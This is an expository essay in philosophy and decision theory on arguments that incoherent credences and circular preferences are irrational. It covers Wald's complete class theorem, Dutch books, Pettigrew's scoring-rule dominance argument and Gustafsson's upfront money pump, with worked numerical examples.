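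Domination by a mixture is a weaker complaint than domination by a single option, even though anybody can toss a coin. An agent who chooses an option dominated by a single alternative is worse off whatever happens. The coin toss averages 1.5 in each of the original states, but it yields either 3 or 0. If we count the way the coin lands as part of the state of the world, there are four states. The mixture gives 3 in two of them and 0 in the other two, while C gives 1 in all four, so an agent who chooses C may well end up better off than one who tosses the coin. The agent who chooses C gives up a higher average in each of the original states, but this is a loss only if the average is the right way to value a gamble.

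The standard reply is that the numbers are utilities, so they already reflect the agent's attitude to gambles. This is fair, but it means we have to know the utilities before we can tell whether an option is dominated. Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and the agent's utility for money is its square root. C then has utility 1 in both states, while the coin toss has expected utility √3 / 2, or about 0.87, so it no longer dominates C. C is now the best choice for any *p* between about 0.42 and 0.58.

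More generally, Curello and colleagues show that making an agent more averse to risk never causes an undominated option to become dominated. *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* (Gafarov and Salcedo, 2014) reports a related result for games. However the players rank the outcomes, domination by single options is the only kind that matters for some utilities consistent with that ranking. So if we see a stranger take the certain dollar, we can't conclude that she chose a dominated option.

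### Preferences go in and probabilities come out

The theorem starts from a table with a number for each option in each state. These numbers exist only if the agent can rank all the outcomes, ranks them transitively, and values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. These conditions are largely the axioms that arguments from the costs of incoherence are supposed to establish, so the theorem assumes them and adds only the probabilities of the states.

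Arbital calls Wald's theorem "the real argument" that an agent who avoids dominated strategies must act as though it weights utilities by probabilities. That seems right about the weights. The theorem is better than a Dutch book in one way, because it doesn't need a bookmaker or an agent who has to post prices. But it cannot show that an agent must have utilities. The job candidate, whose preferences run in a circle, has no utilities to put in the table, and neither does the person who can't compare an apple with an orange. Offered an apple, an orange, or an apple with a one-penny charge, that person can avoid the dominated option by taking either the orange or the apple without the charge, and still be unable to compare the two.

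One might try to derive preferences from the same mathematics by replacing the states with the things an agent values. Arbital does something like this with a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget on saving ten-year-olds and seventy-year-olds. Either his spending fits some constant rate of exchange between the two kinds of lives, or he could have saved more of one kind without saving fewer of the other. The straight line through C now gives this rate instead of a probability.

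The argument is good, but it needs a budget that Robert can divide finely, just as the original needs a coin. Suppose he must spend everything on one of three programmes, which save 300 children, 300 old people, or 100 of each. No rate of exchange between children and old people makes the last programme the best choice, yet neither of the others saves at least as many people in both groups. Even when he can divide the money, the argument finds a rate only for that one budget. It doesn't show that he had this rate in mind or will use it next year.

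An agent can also avoid dominated options and still choose very badly according to her own probabilities. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in the first state and chooses B = (0, 3) over A = (3, 0). By her credences, B has an expected value of 0.3 and A has an expected value of 2.7. But B is undominated, since it is the best choice for someone who thinks the second state more likely.

An agent's choice can fit a probability even when its preferences do not. Suppose someone always picks the option with the best worst case and is allowed to mix A and B. She chooses the coin toss, because it guarantees an average of 1.5. That is also a best choice for someone who gives each state a probability of 1/2. But she strictly prefers the toss to both A and B, which no expected-utility maximiser could do, because the value of the toss lies between the values of A and B. In *Abraham Wald's complete class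 theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) makes the general point that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility theory and still always choose as if she obeyed it.

### One decision problem at a time

The theorem also covers only one fixed decision problem, and the probabilities that justify a choice in one problem may differ from those that justify a choice in the next. For example, in a simplified version of Greinecker and Kuzmics's main example, an asset will be worth either $1 or nothing. A trader thinks the chance of $1 is between 0.25 and 0.75, and she judges each trade by the least favourable probability in that range. If the price is 40 cents, she won't buy, because the asset might be worth only 25 cents on average, and she won't sell, because it might be worth 75 cents on average. She won't trade at 60 cents either.

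Each refusal makes sense by itself. Staying out at 40 cents is a best choice for someone whose credence is exactly 0.4, and staying out at 60 cents is a best choice for someone whose credence is exactly 0.6. Nobody could have both credences at once, but the theorem doesn't rule out both refusals because it applies to each problem separately.

Suppose the trader has to leave instructions before she learns the price. She knows that 40 and 60 cents are equally likely, and that the price carries no information about the asset. "Never trade" earns her nothing. "Buy at 40, sell at 60" has an even chance of gaining 60 cents or losing 40, whichever value the asset turns out to have. Its average gain is therefore 10 cents in both states, so it strictly dominates "never trade". The random price plays the same role as the coin in the earlier example. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a similar result for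 their whole model. If no probabilities would justify a set of instructions of this kind, another set strictly dominates it.

The trader would choose the better instructions if she had to choose in advance, since they have the best worst case. So whether she chooses a dominated option depends on when she has to decide. The theorem doesn't show that she should always act as though she had left instructions for every price. That requires a further principle. If she only ever meets one price, it is hard to see what she has lost by refusing to trade.

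Wald's own theorem was about whole policies, which specify an action for each possible observation, and it also supports conditionalization. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one part for each possible observation, and the agent can maximize each part without affecting the others. So after any observation that had a positive probability, the best policy takes an action that maximizes expected utility under the probabilities conditional on that observation.

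Part of a policy can look like a dominated option when viewed alone. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, describe a chief executive who pays 1 to start a project and then pulls out, losing 1 whether or not the project would have succeeded. Never investing would have cost nothing. Suppose, though, she thought success 75% likely and knew she would learn the truth before a second payment of 1. Success would bring in 4, for a profit of 2. Her policy of investing and then stopping on bad news had an expected profit of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, but critics who saw only the loss might call her incompetent.

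De Oliveira and Lamba can still identify some bad decisions by looking at many firms. A firm that pulls out loses 1 and a firm that carries on gains at most 2, so if more than two thirds of the firms in this position pull out, the group loses money on average and would have done better not to invest. The general question of when one whole plan is worse than another is part of the topic of choices made in sequence.

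### Judgements of what is more likely

Most people don't have exact credences, but they will readily say that one thing is more likely than another. These judgements can be incoherent too. Suppose someone thinks the horse Red is more likely to win a race than Blue, but also thinks "Blue or Green" is more likely to win than "Red or Green". No probabilities fit both judgements, because adding Green's probability to each side doesn't change which side is larger.

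Suppose also that these are the only three horses, one of them must win, and she holds two $1 tickets, one on Blue and one on "Red or Green". Together they pay exactly $1 whichever horse wins. Suppose she pays a cent to swap the Blue ticket for one on Red, and another cent to swap "Red or Green" for "Blue or Green", because she thinks each new ticket is more likely to pay. The new tickets also pay exactly $1 together, so she would have been two cents better off keeping the original ones, whichever horse wins.

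Icard (2016) uses Pearce's lemma to prove a general theorem of this kind in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*. An agent's preferred acts leave her systematically open to domination if and only if no probability measure or set of probability measures can represent her comparative judgements. An argument from this theorem to a conclusion about rationality still depends on how her judgements guide her acts. In the horse race, for instance, she has to make the two swaps separately, without noticing that together they gain her nothing.

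Allowing a set of measures makes the conclusion weaker than de Finetti's, and I think more believable, because someone may have no view on whether Red or Blue is more likely to win. A set with some measures that favour Red and others that favour Blue can represent her opinions. She can leave the question open without exposing herself to this kind of domination.

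## Dominated beliefs: other credences serve better in every case

The rain bettor makes a mistake when she buys both tickets, because she would have been 20 cents better off declining them. It is less clear that her credences are a mistake. Pettigrew (2018), in *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument*, points out that a dominated choice is irrational because another available choice was certain to serve the agent better. The same complaint about the bettor's credences would require other credences that are certain to serve her better, and the Dutch book theorem does not show that any exist.

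The theorem and its converse show only that coherent credences never lead to a sure loss of this kind. The bettor may never meet a bookmaker with those two tickets, and her credences might do well in the decisions she does face. Even if she does meet one, she loses a little for certain, while coherent credences might have led her to risk losing a lot.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives an example in which incoherent credences guide choices better than coherent ones. A coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. One agent has credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, so a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on each outcome from her for 99.4 cents in total and collect $1. Another agent has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from him. Each must choose between an option worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails and an option worth −1 on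 heads and 6 on tails. At the true chances, the first option is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. The second is the better choice for anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3, so the incoherent agent takes it and the coherent agent doesn't. Her credences do at least as well as his, at the true chances, in every two-option decision about the coin.

### The same objection to money pumps

Pettigrew's objection applies to preferences as well as credences. Circular preferences like the job candidate's can require a series of choices that is worse than refusing every swap. But this doesn't show that the candidate would be better off with other preferences, given all the choices he will face.

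*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (Pettigrew 2019) also raises a second objection to both kinds of argument, about the link between attitudes and choices. A credence doesn't have to produce the matching bets, because it could keep its ties to hopes, plans and other beliefs without leading to any bets. If the link is very probable but not certain, the sure loss may be rare. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and each credence independently has a 99% chance of producing the matching bet. The chance that she makes all 1,000 bets is about 1 in 23,000.

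Perhaps, then, rationality requires her to bet as her credences recommend. Pettigrew replies that this makes the argument self-defeating, because if her credences are irrational, she ought to correct them before she bets, and the corrected credences won't recommend the losing bets.

This second objection seems less damaging than the first. A defender can say that the bets show which choices her credences support, without claiming that she ought to make those choices. But if her credences support a bad choice in one contrived problem, it doesn't follow that other credences would support better choices overall.

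### Scoring a credence by the choices it guides

Pettigrew's repair is to look for other credences that serve the agent better in every case. He first measures how well a credence guides choices across all the decisions the agent might face, not only those the bookmaker offers.

Suppose someone offers the rain bettor a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. If her credence in rain is *x*, she buys whenever the price is below 2*x* dollars.

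- If it rains, she should have bought at any price. She misses out with probability 1 − *x*, and the average profit she misses is then also 1 − *x* dollars. Her average shortfall is (1 − *x*)².
- If it stays dry, she should never have bought. She buys with probability *x* and pays *x* dollars on average, so her average shortfall is *x*².

The Brier score averages or adds up these squared gaps, so with random prices of this kind, it measures money lost through bad choices. The example comes from Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), which builds on a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish. Other distributions of decisions lead to other scores. For example, if the important decisions depend on whether a credence is close to 0 or 1, as with insurance against a house fire, a logarithmic score fits better.

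In general, let *P*(*D*) be the probability that the agent faces decision problem *D*, whose options depend only on whether some proposition is true. Pettigrew's score for a credence *p* in that proposition, when it is true, is

*g*(1, *p*) = Σ *P*(*D*) × U(the option that *p* recommends in *D*, given that the proposition is true),

where the sum runs over the decision problems and becomes an integral if there are infinitely many. The score when the proposition is false, *g*(0, *p*), is defined in the same way. Higher is better here, whereas a lower Brier score is better, because the Brier score measures the shortfall from the best available choice. The two ways of scoring rank credences identically.

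The second step is to show that this score is *strictly proper*, which means that an agent with any credence *p* expects *p* to score better than every other credence. In each decision problem, an agent who acts on *p* chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to *p*. She therefore expects that acting on another credence *q* would never do better, and that it would do worse in any problem where different options are strictly best according to *p* and *q*. As long as such problems have positive probability, she expects *q* to do worse on average.

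The Brier score penalizes a credence by its squared distance from the truth. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 therefore expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and would expect 0.2425 if she used 0.65 instead. Under some other natural measures of error, she would expect a lower penalty from a credence other than her own. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, for example, she would expect 0.48 from 0.6 and 0.47 from 0.65.

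Plain distance can even favour incoherence. Levinstein imagines an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. Whichever ball comes out, credences of 1/3 in each colour are off by a total of 4/3, while credences of 0 in each are off by a total of 1.

### The theorem of Predd and colleagues

The last step uses a theorem that Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved about forecasts. Take a finite list of events, score the credence in each with a continuous, strictly proper rule, and add up the scores. Then:

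- for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores strictly better in every state;
- for any coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every state.

In the rain case, the Brier penalties are:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

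If the bettor is offered a $2 ticket on rain and another on no rain, each at a random price, she ends up on average 52 cents worse off than if she had made the best possible choices. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 she would end up 50 cents worse off, so switching to them would save her two cents on average whether or not it rains.

The proof is geometric. Her credences are the point (0.6, 0.6), and the truth is the corner (1, 0) if it rains or (0, 1) if it stays dry. The coherent credences are the points on the line between these two corners, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from her point to the true corner. The nearest point to hers on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, moving there reduces the squared distance to each corner by the squared length of the move, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

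With more events, the coherent credences fill the solid shape whose corners are the possible combinations of truth values. An incoherent agent who moves to the nearest point of that shape still gets closer to every corner. For other proper scores, a measure of separation called a Bregman divergence replaces squared distance.

For the second half of the theorem, suppose some rival is at least as close to every corner as a coherent point is. The rival is then also at least as close to every weighted average of the corners. The coherent point is one of these averages, and its distance from itself is zero, so the rival must be the same point.

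Some coherent credences would therefore give Konek's incoherent agent a lower Brier penalty whichever way the coin lands. The closest to her own are 0.203 in heads and 0.797 in tails, which would lower her penalty by 0.000018, a difference she would hardly notice.

Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) also contains the repair. The repair covers only credences, and in 2018 Pettigrew left open whether something similar would work for preferences. One obstacle is that the score requires utilities, which the job candidate doesn't have. To say that other preferences would serve him better, we would need a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the preferences in question.

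### Which decisions, and which credences

The argument assumes that the probability distribution over decision problems doesn't depend on the bettor's credences or on the weather. The distribution also affects which coherent credences beat hers. Suppose she receives three random offers on rain for every one on no rain. Her total penalty is then 3 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.84 if it rains and 3 × 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.24 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 1.00 in either case, so they no longer beat hers if it rains. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 do beat hers in both cases, with penalties of 0.81 and 1.21. But no coherent pair beats hers under both distributions, so if she doesn't know which offers to expect, she can know that some coherent credences would serve her better but not which ones.

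Konek considers whether the weights could instead reflect how much an agent cares about each kind of decision, but rejects this as wishful thinking, because caring about a decision doesn't make the agent more likely to face it.

The distribution must also be varied enough. If the only decision that depends on rain is whether to take an umbrella, and she takes it whenever her credence is above 0.4, then credences of 0.5 and 0.6 serve her equally well. The score is then no longer strictly proper, so the theorem guarantees only that some coherent credences do at least as well as hers in every state.

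The argument also assumes that scores add up across propositions. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) extends the theorem to scores that are not sums. But adding scores also reflects an assumption that each decision uses only one credence, which is harder to give up.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, describes a man with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. But his credences in rain with wind and rain without wind are 0.2 each, which add up to only 0.4, and his credences in the two dry possibilities are 0.3 each. He must pay £4 for a bet on either rain or no rain that pays £10 if he wins. If he considers only whether it will rain, the bet on rain looks better. If he considers the four combinations of rain and wind, the bet on no rain looks better. So his credences alone don't determine what he will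 choose, and we can't score them by his choices until we know which ones he uses.

The same problem affects the rain bettor. The score rests on the assumption that she prices the rain ticket by her credence in rain alone, which Hedden questioned in the Dutch book argument. If she used both credences, she would make the same choices as someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and lose nothing by being incoherent.

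Pettigrew partially defends this assumption. Suppose two people have a credence of 0 in no rain, but one has a credence of 0.01 in rain and the other 0.99. If each used both credences, they would have to accept the same prices for bets on rain, including £99 for a bet that pays £100. It seems reasonable for the first to refuse that price even if the second accepts it. This makes pricing by a single credence look permissible, but the score depends on agents actually choosing that way.

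Even if we grant all of this, the guarantee is only about averages. Suppose the bettor is offered a $2 rain ticket at $1.10 and a $2 dry ticket at $1.50. With her own credences she buys only the rain ticket, and if it rains she makes 90 cents. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 she would have bought neither. If we count the prices as part of the state of the world, the coherent credences no longer do better in every state, just as tossing a coin between two options stopped being better in every state once we counted how the coin landed. We still have a good reason to prefer the coherent credences before she knows the prices, provided that averages are the right way to compare them.

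### When an opponent chooses the bets

The guarantee disappears if someone chooses the decisions in response to the agent's credences or to the facts. Suppose the bettor must post prices, and an opponent who already knows the weather buys a $1 ticket from her on the outcome that will occur. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, she receives 60 cents and owes $1, so she loses 40 cents. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, she would lose 50 cents, so her incoherent credences do better than the coherent ones in both states.

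This opponent knows more than she does. Coherence protects her from a sure loss against a bookmaker who knows only her prices, but this follows from de Finetti's converse theorem, not from the average score. So Pettigrew's argument suits an agent who faces decisions that no opponent has picked, while the older argument suits one who has to post prices for an opponent.

An opponent also gives the agent a reason to misstate her credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, point out that if she suspects her opponent's fair price is higher than hers, she should announce a higher price than her own. If she values the rain ticket at 60 cents and thinks he values it at 80, she can post a price of 70 and expect to sell him the ticket for 10 cents more than she thinks it is worth. A proper score removes this incentive because nobody chooses a side after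 seeing her forecast.

### Infinitely many bets and forecasts

De Finetti used both a betting standard and a scoring standard. The betting standard requires that no finite set of bets at the agent's prices leaves her worse off than abstaining by at least some fixed amount in every state. The scoring standard requires that, for any finite set of her forecasts, no rival set scores better by at least some fixed amount in every state. He proved that, under the Brier score, forecasts meet one standard exactly when they meet the other. Schervish and colleagues show that forecasts can meet one standard and fail the other when the agent adds up infinitely many bets or scores.

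Suppose someone will pick a positive whole number, and an agent is certain that one will be picked but has a credence of 0 in each particular number. Her credences are finitely additive but not countably additive, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. She values a ticket that pays $1 if a given number is picked at $0, so she is willing to give away one such ticket for every number. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses $1 whatever happens and would have done better to give away none.

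Her forecasts do better under the Brier score, where no rival can beat her in every state. Her total penalty is 1 in every state, since she is wrong only about the number that comes up. Suppose a rival forecasts *q*ᵢ for each number *i*, with at least one *q*ᵢ different from 0, and let *d* be the sum of the squares of the *q*ᵢ. If number *i* comes up, the rival's penalty is 1 − 2*q*ᵢ + *d*. To beat her in every state, he would need every *q*ᵢ to be greater than *d*/2. But if infinitely many forecasts are all above the same positive number, their squares add up to infinity, and so does his penalty.

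When an agent combines infinitely many unconditional forecasts, credences that are finitely but not countably additive can fail the betting standard while still meeting the scoring standard. Schervish and colleagues prove the scoring result for a broad class of proper scores, provided that the expected total error and penalty are finite and the scores do not become arbitrarily steep. They attribute the difference to the bettor's option to abstain, which a forecaster lacks. For anyone who already doubts books made of infinitely many bets, this result removes one reason to accept countable additivity.

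Both standards can fail for conditional forecasts. Suppose a fair coin decides how someone will pick the number. If it lands heads, the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... If it lands tails, the agent again has a credence of 0 in each number. Her credence in heads is 0.5, but her credence in heads given any particular number is 1, because that number has a positive chance only if the coin lands heads.

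She will sell a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents. For each number, she will also pay $1 for a $1 ticket on heads, with the bet called off if another number comes up. Together these bets lose her 50 cents whatever happens. Add the Brier penalty for her forecast of heads to the penalty for her conditional forecast given the number that comes up, and her total is 0.25 on heads and 1.25 on tails. A rival who forecasts 0.75 throughout has a lower total in both cases, 0.125 on heads and 1.125 on tails.

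Her credence in heads lies outside the range of her credences in heads given each number, which statisticians call *nonconglomerability*. Any credences that are finitely but not countably additive have this fault for some way of dividing up the possibilities, while countably additive credences never have it when there are countably many cases. An agent who wants to meet either standard for every countable collection of conditional forecasts therefore needs countably additive credences.

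## Money pumps: paying for what could have been kept free

The job candidate's credences may be coherent, but his preferences form a cycle. He prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A).

One payment is enough to make the argument. Let A− be contract A with a $20 fee to the dean, and suppose the candidate still prefers A− to B. A− is a *souring* of A, meaning that it is certainly worse in one thing he cares about and otherwise the same. He starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers:

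1. to swap A for C;
2. if he accepts, to swap C for B;
3. if he accepts again, to swap B for A−.

A candidate who treats each offer as his last accepts all three and ends up with A−, although he could have kept A for free by refusing the first offer.

### How foresight stops the standard pump

Losing money to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational, so the argument works only if the candidate knows all the offers in advance. He can then use backward induction, predicting his later choices and basing his earlier ones on those predictions.

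At the third offer he would choose A− over B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A−, while refusing it would leave him with C. He prefers C to A, and presumably also to A with a fee, so he would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A. He accepts it, refuses the second, and ends up with C without paying.

A plan alone may not keep him from paying the fee, so he has to predict what he will do. Since his preferences run in a circle, no contract is best, and he needs some other rule for choosing a plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a rule that excludes an option only if he prefers some available alternative both to that option and to everything the option beats. This excludes A−, because he prefers A both to A− and to B, the only contract that A− beats. But he may plan to make two swaps and stop at B. Once he holds B, he can no longer get A, so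 the rule no longer excludes A−, and he pays the fee.

### The Upfront Money Pump

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works on agents who use backward induction, and discussed it in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). In a simplified version, the dean makes three offers in all, repeating any that the candidate refuses. The candidate would accept the last offer, whatever it was. Working back from there, he sees that he will end up with A− if he accepts the first offer and B if he refuses it. He prefers A−, so he makes all three swaps and pays.

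This prediction requires the candidate to trust that he would choose rationally after refusing the first offer, even though, by his own reasoning, refusing it would be irrational. If he expects one mistake to lead to others, he may get a different answer.

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by changing the order of the offers. The candidate again starts with A, but now the offers stop as soon as he accepts one.

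| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap A for A− | A− | B | Accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

The table is read from the bottom up. At the third offer the candidate would take C, which he prefers to A. So at the second offer he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A− and B, and he takes A−, paying the dean $20 for a contract he already had.

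The candidate pays in this pump because he looks ahead, so foresight does not protect him. He can keep A only by refusing three times, and he knows he would not. A short-sighted candidate would do better. He would refuse to give away $20, refuse to swap A for B, and then swap A for C at no charge. The standard pump therefore works only on the short-sighted candidate, and the upfront pump only on the far-sighted one.

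The upfront pump also requires a weaker assumption about the candidate's rationality, because it doesn't assume that he would choose rationally after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The candidate would then still be rational at the second offer. If refusing that offer were rational too, he would go on to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer cannot be rational, and he would accept B. Since he prefers A− to B, refusing the first offer was not rational either.

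The fee can be large. Suppose the candidate keeps each of his three preferences even when the option he prefers costs one cent more. The dean can then prepare a long series of offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, going backwards around the circle and ending with C for one cent. The same reasoning leads the candidate to accept the first offer, A for $1,000,000.02, so the dean never has to make the other hundred million or so.

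The candidate arguably does nothing wrong when he pays. He cannot make his later self refuse B and C, so A− is the best he can get. Gustafsson agrees that the choice seems rational given the preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, because only they stop the candidate from keeping A.

### Compared with walking away

Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability says when a payment of this kind is irrational. Suppose that

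- X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X−;
- two plans are available to the agent, one leading to X and the other to X−;
- the plan leading to X is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers;
- the agent knows what decision problem it faces.

Then a rational agent does not follow the plan that leads to X−. A plan is available if the agent could follow it intentionally, whether or not the agent will.

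The principle compares the agent's result only with the result of walking away, so an agent does not violate it by missing some other, better plan. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes such a case. Let A+ be contract A with a small bonus, and suppose the candidate still prefers C to A+. The dean offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A+, and any refusal ends the dealings. The candidate would refuse the last swap, so he would refuse the second, and so he refuses the first. He keeps A when he could have had A+. This is a poor result, but it is the same as the result of walking away, and nobody has taken anything from him.

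A broader principle that condemned people for every missed benefit would condemn too many. Suppose someone keeps offering you a little more money, without end. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Whatever you do, you miss a sure benefit merely because you like money, which is no fault. Gustafsson therefore counts only payments for what the agent could have kept by walking away. This also excludes his Three-Way Money Pump, in which the agent always ends up with a soured contract, but it may not be a soured version of the one the agent started with.

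A successful pump leaves the agent worse off in every state than if it had made no trade, so it is a sure loss in the broad sense. The rain bettor finds each of her two tickets acceptable on its own, and they guarantee a loss only in combination. The candidate, however, would never accept A− in place of A if that were the only offer. He accepts it because of what he would do later, and if the dean cancelled the later offers, he would keep his $20. He also has no false or conflicting beliefs, and he predicts his own choices correctly.

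He does not prefer dominated options either. Asked to choose once between A and A−, he takes A. Asked to choose once among A, A−, B and C, he would still not take A− if he followed the rule that excludes it. He pays only because the dean spreads the choice over several offers, with A available at the end only if he has refused everything else.

### The assumptions behind the argument

To conclude that circular preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs the Principle of Unexploitability and five other assumptions:

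- The agent uses backward induction at choice points that it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- If a rational agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some souring of X to Y. This ensures that there is a fee small enough for the pump to work.
- Whether an option is rational depends only on those parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
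- The pump is a possible situation.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, then rationality forbids those preferences in every situation. This is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability.

The second assumption may fail for someone who cares only about whole coins and would not give up even one to get A instead of B. The dean could then ask that person to accept a small chance of losing a coin instead. The dean would no longer be sure of a profit, but he would still risk nothing.

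Preferential Invulnerability allows Gustafsson to ignore how likely an agent is to meet a money pump. Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think this unlikely. Gustafsson replies that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situation it is in. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but it means that the argument is no longer an estimate of any cost. Gustafsson says he does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that circular ones are likely to have bad effects.

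### Agents who remember their plans

Critics reject Decision-Tree Separability more often than any other assumption. A resolute candidate decides at the start to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump, then refuses them because that was his plan, so he keeps A and his $20. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argued that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute.

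Gustafsson goes further and argues that resoluteness is no defence of circular preferences. If the candidate still prefers C to A, all things considered, at the third offer, he acts against his own preference by refusing C. If the plan has changed his preferences so that he now wants A most, he has escaped the pump by giving up his circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. If the plan has made him unable to accept C, like Ulysses tied to the mast, he had an extra option at the start that the original problem did not include.

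The first of these replies seems the weakest. A resolute agent may regard keeping to a good plan as a good reason to refuse C, but Gustafsson answers that a reason for adopting the plan at the first offer may not apply at the third, when the dean can no longer take the $20. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether a rational agent should judge each choice separately or the plan as a whole.

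Under a milder defence, which Arif Ahmed calls self-regulation, the agent avoids, where possible, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list. The candidate would not choose A− from the full list, so he refuses the first offer in the upfront pump. Gustafsson replies that the argument for accepting still applies to the candidate, and describes another pump that self-regulation does not block.

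Suppose the dean will draw one of the three contracts at random for the candidate. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave the candidate alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer a swap for $40: A for C, B for A or C for B. If the candidate's preferences are strong enough, he will accept whichever swap he is offered. He will therefore end up with a random contract either way, having paid $20 if he accepts the first offer and $40 if he refuses it. Both outcomes are worse than a free draw, but he must either accept or refuse, so self-regulation cannot require him to avoid both. He pays the $20 because refusing would lead him to pay $40.

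### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another defence is that the candidate's preferences do not conflict. Perhaps he prefers A− to B in general, but prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A". He can then refuse the first offer in the upfront pump without acting against any preference, because A− in that pump is a different outcome from A− elsewhere.

Some redescriptions of this kind are clearly legitimate. In an example from Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are different outcomes, and he ranks them differently, so his preferences only look circular.

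If we allowed every redescription, though, no choices could count against anyone's preferences, because we could always find some difference between the outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This permits the distinction about cowardice, since someone may reasonably care about being a coward.

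It permits the candidate's distinction only if he is allowed to care, for its own sake, about having missed the chance to keep A. Gustafsson thinks he is not. In the standard pump, A has already gone by the time the dean offers A−, so refusing A− because he missed that chance is like refusing to sell a bad investment because of what it cost. The upfront pump is a harder case because the candidate still holds A at the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the candidate knows he will not keep A, so he should already treat it as lost.

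This answer may be right, but it changes the kind of argument being made. Although the axioms don't restrict what an agent cares about, Gustafsson has to say that some concerns are irrational in themselves in order to defend the axioms with a money pump. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Someone who hates having been pumped, and would give up a better contract to avoid it, has not contradicted himself.

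### Where the method runs out

The upfront pump needs a circle of strict preferences, but transitivity also forbids other patterns. Suppose someone prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Gustafsson uses small fees to turn this pattern into a circle. Let A− be A minus a fee small enough that A− ≻ B. If any fee breaks an indifference, then C ≻ A−, and C− ≻ A− when C− is C minus a still smaller fee. Because the person is indifferent between B and C, the fee on C also gives B ≻ C−. So A− ≻ B ≻ C− ≻ A−, and the upfront pump applies.

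The step about fees is a special case of transitivity, and some people would deny it. They might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1. Gustafsson replies that such an "indifference" behaves like a preferential gap, and he has a separate money pump for gaps. His arguments for completeness and independence raise questions about whole plans, so they belong in the discussion of plans.

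The method fails for continuity, the fourth axiom. The person described earlier prefers two candy bars (A) to one (B), but will not run any risk of sudden death (C) for the second bar. She therefore prefers B to any gamble between A and C that includes some chance of death. She would also pay some small fee, say a penny, to have A instead of B. So she would rather have two bars and be a penny poorer than take any such gamble, however small its chance of death.

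Suppose she holds a gamble of this kind. Bales points out that she will pay a penny to remove the risk however small it is, whether 10%, 1% or 0.01%. But she gets something for her penny, because if the gamble would have killed her, she is much better off for having paid. Her new position is therefore not a souring of the old one, and she has suffered no guaranteed loss. Bales calls her "quasi-exploitable".

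The opposite violation is being willing to accept any risk of C for some chance of A. Someone with this preference will also pay a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small chance of A.

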